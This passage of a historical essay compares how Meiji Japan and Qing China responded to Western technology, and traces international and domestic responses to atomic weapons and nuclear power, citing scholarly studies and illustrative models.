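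In August 1871, with about 10,000 loyal troops in the capital, the new government issued a single decree that turned the domains into prefectures under governors it appointed. This removed some 260 veto players. The government took over the domains' debts and gave each former lord a tenth of his old revenue as private income, and none of the lords took up arms.

That December about half of Japan's leaders left the country. The court noble Iwakura Tomomi took some fifty officials around the United States and Europe for 21 months, to prepare to revise the treaties and to study how Western countries worked. Western governments refused to renegotiate, but the visitors toured factories, schools and parliaments. The ministers who stayed behind had agreed to make no major changes while the mission was away, but they introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, and conscription and a national land tax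 in 1873.

Japan's first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, opened in October 1872. British engineers built it, partly with money borrowed in London, but the government owned it. The shogunate had given an American diplomat permission to build the line, and the new government refused to honour the permit because it did not want a foreigner to control the railway.

### The revolts against the reforms

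Many Japanese hated these reforms. Peasants rose against conscription, the schools and the land tax in 1873 and 1874, and some uprisings that decade involved as many as 100,000 farmers. In several prefectures, people believed that the government was draining its subjects' blood and sending it along the new telegraph lines to foreigners, who drank it.

The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had more to lose. Conscription ended their monopoly on bearing arms. In 1876 the government banned them from wearing swords in public and replaced their stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less. Several samurai revolts failed between 1874 and 1876. Saigo Takamori had commanded the new regime's armies, then quit the government in a dispute over Korea. In 1877 he led tens of thousands of Satsuma samurai in the last and largest revolt. A largely conscript army defeated them within the year.

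The government executed many of the ringleaders, but it also made concessions. It cut the land tax from 3% of the land's value to 2.5% in 1877 and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. So Japan fits the claim that protest will come, but not the claim that it makes the response worse. The protests made the reforms more bearable without stopping them, although this depended on a government strong enough to win every battle.

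### China's arsenals and the Woosung railway

The Qing dynasty, which had ruled China since 1644, faced a worse crisis. From 1850 to 1864 it fought the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed about twenty million people, and in 1860 British and French troops occupied Beijing. In 1861 it began the Self-Strengthening movement, led mainly by provincial officials who had raised armies against the rebels.

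Li Hongzhang, a leader of China's Self-Strengthening movement, helped to found the Jiangnan Arsenal in 1865 by acquiring an American machine shop in Shanghai. Shipyards, technical schools, coal mines, telegraph lines and a steamship company followed. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) describes how the arsenals and schools also spread Western science through translated textbooks. But the movement left landholding, taxation and the classical examinations for officials largely unchanged, and created neither national schooling nor conscription. Conservative officials called the reformers traitors. In 1881 the court recalled a group of students from the United States before most of them had finished their degrees.

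China's first railway was built without government permission, which complicates its reputation as a symbol of backwardness. Jardine, Matheson & Co., a British trading firm, wanted a line from Shanghai to the river port of Woosung, about 15 km away. Chinese officials had repeatedly refused to allow railways, so the firm bought the land through a front company that claimed to be building a road. Trains started running on the first section in the summer of 1876. In August one killed a man, and in October the government agreed to buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver, payable over a year. The trains ran until the last payment and carried about 188,000 passengers. In October 1877 Shen Baozhen, the viceroy in charge of the region, took possession of the railway and had it dismantled.

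Koyama and colleagues mention local unrest, but other residents petitioned to keep the trains. Government officials usually objected that railways would help foreign armies advance, disturb feng shui (the harmony of the landscape, on which people believed their fortunes depended), anger officials and peasants, and destroy common people's livelihoods. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (Pong, 1973) argues that historians long dismissed these reasons, even though officials had seriously debated railway policy in the same terms. The fear of foreign control was reasonable, because during the negotiations a British diplomat claimed that Woosung was part of the port of Shanghai, where foreigners already had special rights. The railway's builders had also deceived the government, and according to Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads*, officials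 scrapped the line partly to put that right.

This explains why China bought the railway but not why it tore up the track. Japan had also refused to let a foreigner own its first line, but it then built the line itself. Shen meant to reuse the rails in Taiwan, but the money ran out and they rusted on the shore. China's next railway, a short colliery line, opened in 1881. By 1894 China had fewer than 500 km of track, while Japan, though far smaller, had more than 3,000 km.

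### The war of 1894 to 1895

In 1894 both countries sent troops to Korea, which had long paid tribute to China, and went to war over control of it. Japan won on land and at sea. China's northern fleet lost a major battle in September 1894, and Japan captured or sank what remained of it the following February. Under the peace treaty China gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay 200 million taels, about 700 times the price of the Woosung railway.

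Elman argues that the defeat led critics after 1895 to look for faults in Self-Strengthening that would explain the result, and to forget how much it had achieved. He cites the historian Allen Fung, who found that China's armies were well equipped early in the war and lost because Japanese troops were better trained and outnumbered them in the main battles. Others still blame poor weapons. For the losses at sea, the historian John Rawlinson pointed to China's reliance on competing regional squadrons instead of a national navy. If Fung and Rawlinson are right, China acquired the technology but failed to train an army to one standard and bring its forces together, which only a national government could do.

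The Qing court announced reforms like Japan's only in 1901, nearly sixty years after Wei Yuan's warning. Japan abolished its domains a little under thirty years after that warning and eighteen years after Perry's arrival.

### Why a ruler might block a useful technology

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models why many rulers did not welcome new technology, even though it would have given them a richer country to tax. New technology enriches rival groups, gathers workers in cities and causes unrest where the ruler does not expect it. A ruler may therefore block it if he fears losing power more than he values growth. A promise of compensation would not remove this fear, because a ruler who has lost power cannot make his successors keep the promise.

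In the model, a new technology costs nothing and multiplies output by α. The ruler decides whether to adopt it, and his subjects then decide whether to replace him with a rival, who would certainly adopt it. The ruler adopts if

α × P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

The P on the left is the ruler's chance of keeping power if he adopts, and the P on the right is his chance if he refuses. Both stay between 0 and 1. μ measures his advantage over a rival, and γ measures how much greater that advantage is when he refuses. Subtracting α − 1 accounts for the growth his subjects could have by replacing him.

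The following figures are an invented illustration, in which the technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (openly contested) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 (in between) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
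| 0.5 (secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with a strong rival has to adopt new technology or be replaced by someone who will, while a secure ruler can adopt it without risk. A ruler between these extremes is safe only as long as nothing changes, so he blocks the technology and gives up the growth it would bring. With these numbers, he blocks it whenever μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

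A foreign threat gives a ruler more reason to adopt a new technology, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose he has a 50% chance of escaping conquest with the old technology and 55% with the new. At μ = 0.35 he would have blocked the technology in peacetime, but now he adopts it, because adopting yields 0.51 and blocking 0.50. At μ = 0.2 he still blocks it, because adopting yields only 0.42. In this example, the threat changes the decision only for rulers who were already close to adopting.

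Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to Japan. They interpret the shogunate's restrictions on foreign trade as a calculated way to stay in power, which stopped making sense once Western fleets arrived. The Meiji leaders then modernised in a way that protected their own position. They stripped the lords of power, left much of industry to a few families close to the government, and adopted a Prussian-style constitution that kept an oligarchy in control.

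China is not among Acemoglu and Robinson's cases, though it seems to fit their model. The Qing were a Manchu dynasty ruling a Han Chinese majority, and they had barely survived the Taiping Rebellion. But nobody has measured μ for the Qing court or the shogunate, and it is easy to choose a value afterwards that fits the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations speculative. The fate of rulers who did modernise is better evidence for the model. The shogunate fell fifteen years after Perry's arrival, while it was modernising. When the Qing finally reformed, they created provincial assemblies that helped to overthrow them in 1911 and 1912. Rulers therefore had good reason to fear that modernising would cost them power, although refusing to change was also dangerous.

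The payments to Japan's lords are harder to reconcile with the model. The lords gave up their domains in return for an income that depended on the new government keeping its promise, which it largely did. The troops in the capital no doubt helped persuade them, but it was the samurai, who got much worse terms, who fought the government.

### Taxes, distance and size

A rival explanation is that the Qing government was too weak to carry out reforms like Japan's, whatever its officials thought of them. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, compared the two states before 1850. On the eve of the Opium War, China's government collected at most 2% of national income in tax, while the shogunate collected more than 15% in the lands it ruled directly. These figures are rough because they assume people produced only enough to live on. With different income estimates, the shogunate's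 rate in 1850 was still about four times China's.

Sng and Moriguchi attribute the gap mainly to size. A ruler needs officials to collect taxes, and officials add illegal charges. Peasants tolerate a certain total and revolt if it goes higher. For example, if they will bear 30% of the harvest and officials take 10% for themselves, the ruler can safely take only 20%. In a large country he can inspect fewer of his officials, so they take more and he has to take less. China's eighteen core provinces covered about twelve times the area of Japan and almost ninety times that of the shogun's own lands. By one estimate, county magistrates in the early nineteenth century took about 45 million taels a year illegally, more than the 40 million in silver that reached the treasury.

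Economic growth could make the problem worse because it gave officials more to steal. China's tax revenue fell from the mid-eighteenth century even as its population grew. Between 1751 and 1843, its public grain reserves per person fell by more than half, while the shogunate's rose by about a fifth. Sng and Moriguchi only conjecture that these differences are linked to later industrialisation. In their view, the Meiji government owed much of its energy to the strong state it inherited from the Tokugawa period.

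Koyama and colleagues extended the argument past 1850 by considering where threats came from. Japan was small enough for one central government to defend all of it, so foreign pressure pushed it to unite. China faced Russia by land and the naval powers by sea, thousands of kilometres apart, and in 1874 its leading officials argued over which frontier should come first. Defending both from one centre was very expensive, so power shifted to the provinces, leaving the government with too little presence in the interior to push through unpopular reforms. In their simulation, a reform that raised income by half was not worthwhile for a divided China, while one that tripled income was. Officials who expected different gains could therefore rationally disagree. Koyama and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to make the pattern clear, so it shows that the explanation is consistent but does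 not establish that it is true.

Popular resistance in both countries supports the state-capacity explanation. Japanese peasants feared the telegraph as much as Chinese villagers did, and the samurai were unusually attached to the old order. If public resistance had decided the outcome, industrialization should have stalled in Japan too. The difference was that Japan's government could put down a revolt and pay for a school system.

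Yet weakness does not explain every choice the Qing made. They paid 285,000 taels for the Woosung railway in order to remove it, more than the 250,000 taels that the Jiangnan Arsenal first spent on production facilities. Their revenue was not fixed by geography, since they introduced new taxes on trade from the 1850s onwards and used them to fund arsenals and shipyards. Railways and telegraphs would have made distant officials easier to supervise, so by delaying them the court prolonged its own weakness. China's size was not an insurmountable obstacle either, since a later Chinese state has governed far more people and issued binding rules on AI.

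Rigidity among China's leaders therefore mattered mostly because the state was weak. The divided court could not easily override local opposition, and conservatives could point to real drawbacks. Japan's rulers also disagreed, mainly over the speed and method of reform, but they had the means to carry out what they agreed on.

### Whether a revolution counts as a response

Japan's reforms after 1868 largely meet the tests of a coherent response. The government enforced them, revised the land tax and the school law when they proved too harsh, and kept its opponents from undoing the reforms. The reforms also served their aim, since Japan stayed independent and, in July 1894, just before the war with China, Britain agreed to give up its citizens' exemption from Japanese courts.

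But the government that passed these tests had come to power by overthrowing the shogunate, which had faced the problem first. Japan therefore shows that a country can adapt to a technological shock, but not that the institutions in place when the shock arrives can do so. The shogunate failed to adapt, and any assessment of how Japan's institutions responded should include the fifteen years from 1853 to 1868 and the thousands of deaths in the civil war and the later revolts.

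How complete the break was is debatable. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Philip Curtin, who thought either side in the civil war would probably have followed similar policies. The new government kept the emperor, took over the domains' tax systems and drew its officials from the samurai. On this view, the old institutions supplied most of what the response needed. But they could not supply a central government with the power to tax the whole country. The tax strength that Sng and Moriguchi measured was split among some 260 treasuries, and combining them took a civil war and then a decree backed by an army. The shogunate was also planning to centralise in 1866 and 1867, and Koyama and colleagues cite evidence that this hastened the war, because Satsuma and Choshu feared they would lose their chance.

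Japan is therefore evidence against the claim that rigidity always blocks adaptation, and partial evidence for the claim that existing governments fail. It does not show that revolution is a reliable remedy. Hong Rengan, one of the leaders of the Taiping Rebellion, wanted China to build railways, but the rebels lost, and the war left the ruling dynasty more dependent on its provinces.

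## Atomic weapons, 1945 to 1970

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. The United States developed the first ones in secret during the Second World War, through the Manhattan Project, and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Qing court took decades to act on what it learned from steam gunboats, but governments everywhere saw at once that the bomb mattered. The bomb is therefore the closest historical case to a sudden, dangerous technology whose importance nobody disputed.

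Some scientists foresaw the political problem before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to begin talks with the Soviet Union on joint control. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, told the US government in the Franck Report that other countries could build a bomb within a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They wanted the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited place first. The government kept the report secret until 1946, so the public warning dates from Hiroshima, and the response lag is counted from then.

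### An American law within a year

In October 1945 Congress took up a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy. Dozens of scientists went to Washington to oppose it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that would put civilians in charge. Truman signed the McMahon Act, officially the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

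The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. Congress could move quickly because the government already owned the factories, so no private industry stood to lose them. Lawmakers only had to decide who would run an existing state monopoly, which is much easier than creating one. They also didn't need any foreign government's consent.

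The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a coherent way to control atomic energy inside the United States. It was enforceable, it lasted, and Congress revised it in 1954 to let companies build reactors. But it could not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, helped by designs that spies had passed on during the war.

### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

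The UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946. To prepare the American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by unanimously rejecting the obvious idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check compliance.

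Their reason was that making reactor fuel and making bombs involve nearly the same steps until late in the process, so an inspector would have to judge what the operators intended. Guarding a single uranium separation plant against theft would take about 300 inspectors, who would need to understand the technology as well as the plant's staff did and to question employees of every rank. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat.

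The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run the mines, refineries and plants that produced fissionable material. The plan centred on uranium because no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would also do its own weapons research, so that it would recognise a new way to make a bomb. Countries could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence.

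This arrangement made cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium plant outside the Authority's control was a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, whereas under a simple ban it might have had a legitimate purpose. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would get them all if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

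The plan was meant to give other governments time to respond if a country set out to make a bomb. In his speech to the UN commission in June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), the American delegate estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years. One that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

Two parts of the plan were weak. One was denaturing, which meant mixing in another form of the same element to make the fuel unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could undo this, but they still relied on it to separate safe activities from dangerous ones. According to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), doubts about the method forced officials to convene a panel of Manhattan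 Project scientists within two weeks of the plan's publication.

The other weakness was the transition, during which the United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, with bomb construction last. Acheson's committee calculated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival one year out of five. The committee did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed

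Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he offered the UN commission a revised version that gave private business a larger role and, above all, added penalties.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left out punishment for violations, to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union would cheat. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against a violator, even if it was the violator, so he proposed to abolish the veto in atomic matters.

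In Tsebelis's terms, Baruch tried to remove the veto players from enforcement, but he needed their agreement to do it. Time magazine reported that delegates who had applauded the speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was also pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

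### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust other countries not to build their own.

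The Soviet Union had good reasons to object to Baruch's plan. The plan called for a survey of the world's uranium while the United States would still be making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. The cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium. The United States could also have used a list of Soviet mines and laboratories to choose targets. Soviet officials expected the United States to control the Authority in practice, because it and its friends dominated the UN.

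Stalin had a simpler reason. He wanted a bomb, and had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Cables from his files, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, record one apparent concession. In November 1946 he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov had suggested it because the Americans were using the Soviet silence on inspection to their advantage. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without any outside control.

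The UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko complained that day that the plan bypassed the Security Council, rewrote the Charter on the veto, and did not begin with a ban on atomic weapons, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, though delegates kept discussing it into 1948.

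### Bad design or an unbridgeable rivalry

Plenty of evidence supports the view that the Baruch Plan failed because of its design. The plan relied on a doubtful technical fix, required the most from the Soviet Union, the weaker side, at the start, and caused a dispute over a veto that hardly mattered. Truman chose Baruch as negotiator to please Congress and soon regretted it. A plan that traded Soviet disclosures for an early halt to American bomb production would at least have been a fairer test of Soviet intentions.

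Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks on international control of atomic weapons, because they failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. The deepest was a conflict between reassurance and security. Any inspection thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. American leaders also wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their lead for years. Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

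The rivalry explanation is stronger, mainly because Stalin's programme was under way before there was any plan to reject. It isn't certain, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and Gromyko's recollection conveniently spreads the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also allow that a bargain might have been possible in different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the balance of forces had been more equal.

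If rivalry caused the talks to fail, their failure is poor evidence for the claim about political dysfunction, because there was no agreement that both governments wanted. Each preferred having the bomb to accepting the other's terms. The talks do show that recognising a danger early, and even proposing a radical remedy within a year, does not guarantee a response.

### Secrecy and the loss of oversight

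The McMahon Act put civilians in charge but did not open their work to the public. Categories of nuclear information were "born secret", meaning classified by default until an official released them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by historians in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this system came to be used against critics. The FBI and a congressional committee pursued members of the scientists' federation that had lobbied for civilian control, using leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. Lawyers for the accused often could not see the evidence.

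Secrecy also left the government itself misinformed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, insisted that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. Scientists who disagreed could not argue the point openly, and they turned out to be right. In January 1946 military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves. At the end of that year the United States had fewer than ten. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs there were.

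The historians add that excessive secrecy arguably sped up the arms race. Their best example comes from before the Manhattan Project, when American physicists stopped publishing on fission and Soviet physicists took the silence as a sign that a bomb was possible. But openness helped the Soviet Union too. The US government published a semi-technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Secrecy also had public support. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

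Scientists outside the government had more success when they studied something that officials could not classify, which was the fallout landing on everyone.

### Fallout, baby teeth and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, far more than its designers expected, and showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against the tests, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt. Over the next few years large protest movements formed in Britain and the United States.

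Many protesters worried about strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began to collect baby teeth, which preserve a record of what a child absorbed around the time of birth. Families eventually sent in about 300,000. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The same month, tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate against testing.

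The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force that October.

In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for the test ban treaty, and some insiders did too. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that the women's movement, the disarmament group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had organised a petition of scientists, helped move Kennedy towards a treaty. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. The treaty also closely matched the protesters' complaint about fallout,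 since it banned the tests that spread the most.

Other evidence suggests that their influence was limited. Years of protest did not prevent the return to testing in 1961. Agreement came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy also hoped a treaty would hinder China's bomb programme. A complete ban failed because the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The three governments could agree on a partial ban because each could detect the forbidden tests from outside the others' territory, which avoided the inspection problem that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

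Protest probably explains why testing, rather than some other part of the arms race, became the subject of a treaty. The missile crisis and the ease of detecting tests better explain when the treaty came and how far it went. The tooth survey's contribution is harder to isolate, because the government had been measuring strontium-90 in food and bones since the 1950s and Kennedy did not need the survey to know about it. The survey mainly affected parents. In this case protest did not make the response worse, and it may have helped produce a treaty that largely ended atmospheric testing by its signatories. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

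### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, was the main attempt to prevent this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their civilian plants. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

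Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its own, although dozens had the ability to make or obtain them. The treaty only partly explains this, since many governments had alliances that protected them or never wanted a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Still, the result is better than the consultants of 1946 would have predicted for a system that leaves reactors under national control and relies on inspectors. They were right that countries could cheat, as Iraq did by hiding a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, but they underestimated how well an imperfect system could work when most of its members did not want to.

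Apart from a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, the first binding international rule on nuclear weapons took effect 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect more than 24 years after. The American figures below come from declassified US government records, and the Soviet figures are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

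| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Hiroshima | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | McMahon Act; UN commission votes on the Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,133 | about 4,200 |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 26,008 | about 11,600 |

Between 1946 and 1963 the combined stock of warheads grew about 3,600-fold, doubling every 17 months on average. The count understates the growth in destructive power, because by the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The governments negotiating the treaties controlled this growth, since they were ordering the warheads, but neither treaty limited how many they could own. The combined stock passed 60,000 in the 1980s.

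## Protest against nuclear power in four democracies

Nuclear power stations use heat from a controlled chain reaction to generate electricity. Western governments promoted the technology from the 1950s, and several planned many more reactors after the oil crisis of 1973. Opposition grew over the same years. The protesters against fallout had wanted governments to stop testing weapons, but opponents of nuclear power wanted them to give up an industry, mainly because of the risk of accidents and the lack of a permanent place for radioactive waste. Similar movements arose in countries with very different institutions, so nuclear power is a good case for studying how protest affects policy.

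### Kitschelt's comparison

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He classed each state by how open it was to outside demands, which depends partly on the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. He also classed each by its capacity to carry out decisions, which is greater where the government is centralised, has some control over industry and faces weak courts.

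In his view, the openness of a political system determines protesters' tactics. They will use parties, elections and official inquiries if they can get a hearing that way, and turn to confrontation if they cannot. The state's capacity determines what they can achieve. A strong state can adopt a new policy or press on with the old one, while a weak state tends to end up in a stalemate.

| Country | Open to demands? | Able to carry out decisions? | Predicted tactics | Predicted effect on policy |
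|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Official channels | Substantial new policy |
| United States | Yes | No | Official channels | More access for protesters, then stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Limited reform on the government's terms |
| West Germany | No | No | Both | Little access, then stalemate |

Events up to the mid-1980s mostly fitted this account. Swedish opponents worked through the Centre Party, whose leader became prime minister in 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to finish twelve reactors and close them all by 2010. American opponents relied on licensing hearings and lawsuits, although some also occupied a site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Delmas and Heiman report in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (2001) that US utilities cancelled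 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989, more than half of those they had ordered.

In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched on the site of a reactor at Malville in July 1977. One demonstrator died in a battle with the police, and the government did not change its plans. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compared the share of electricity that governments in 1974 planned to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988. France had planned 68% and reached 70%, while West Germany had planned 47% and reached 34%.

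### Problems with the scheme

Kitschelt had four categories and four countries, so he had no extra case on which to test the scheme. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, classifies the countries differently. He counts West Germany as fairly open because its federal system and strong courts give outsiders many places to intervene. He adds that features that make a state open, such as federalism, also make it weak. If so, states that are both open and strong, as Kitschelt described Sweden, should be very rare. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, finds the scheme clear but thinks it oversimplifies much of what shapes a movement over time.

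Kitschelt's treatment of lawsuits is a more damaging problem. He regarded litigation as a tactic for open states, but Hilson's *Critiquing Kitschelt* argues that he got the level of French litigation wrong and that this error defeats the theory built on it. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that French opponents sued about as often as German ones, relative to the number of reactors. The French opponents achieved less because France had no atomic energy law, and its judges could check only whether officials had followed the procedure for a permit. German law, after an amendment in 1976, required every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology, and judges decided what that meant. The wording of the law and the powers of the courts explain this difference better than a general label such as "open" or "closed".

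Kolb, who worked at a German foundation that funds protest movements, also extended the comparison to 18 countries. He counted the reactors in each that were planned, running or under construction before 1986, and calculated the proportion that opponents might have prevented. That proportion correlated most strongly with division among politicians, and had no significant correlation with the strength of the movement. Openness mattered only in the 14 countries that already had a nuclear programme when the movement began, presumably because opponents there could no longer change the policy and had to obstruct it plant by plant.

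These are correlations across a few countries, and Kolb scored the divisions among politicians himself. Protest may also cause those divisions. In his account of West Germany, for example, branches of both governing parties began to turn against nuclear power after about 10,000 people fought police at the Brokdorf site in late 1976.

### Safety rules and delay

Protest can lead to better safety rules, delay construction, or make a government reverse its policy. Only a reversal makes policy inconsistent, but writers often don't distinguish between these effects.

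The evidence that protest made reactors safer is thin. In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police evicted them, but several thousand people returned, and the occupation lasted most of the year. The Bundestag passed a stricter safety law in August 1976, and Kolb counts it among the results of the protests. But he also says that Wyhl never became more than a regional crisis, and the protests at Brokdorf came after the law. A better example is the federal government's decision in December 1977 to make new reactors conditional on proof that there was a practical way to deal with their waste. That was a reasonable demand, and the government had not made it before the large protests. It is hard to say how much safer these measures made German reactors, because serious accidents are so rare.

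Delay is easier to document. German courts permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, but in 1977 they suspended work at several others. Licensing officials then tried to make each permit "court-proof" by answering every conceivable objection in advance, which took years. Germany issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without the court orders and the changes in safety requirements. A small number of determined people can delay a reactor because it stands on one site and needs a series of permits. The data centres that local groups opposed in the 2020s share both features.

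Delmas and Heiman explain why American courts became useful to opponents of nuclear power only after about 1970, although the institutions were old. In their model, Congress tolerates a range of policies and intervenes only if an agency or a court goes outside it. While Congress was united behind nuclear power, the range was narrow and judges had little freedom to act. Once public opinion shifted and Congress divided, the range widened and moved towards the policies opponents wanted, so judges could impose tougher conditions without being overruled. French judges never had that power, and the model predicts no change in France, however large the protests.

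### Costs and falling demand

Much of the slowdown would have happened without protesters. American utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974 and only 15 afterwards, so orders had collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year but grew much more slowly after the oil crisis. Utilities found they had ordered plants they did not need, while construction costs and interest rates were rising.

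Britain fell further short of its nuclear plans than West Germany did, although its anti-nuclear movement was very weak. It had planned to get 43% of its electricity from nuclear power but by 1988 got 19%, mostly because of problems within its nuclear industry. In France, the new Socialist government cancelled a bitterly contested plant at Plogoff in 1981. It also cut the wider programme modestly, but more because it expected surplus electricity than because of protest.

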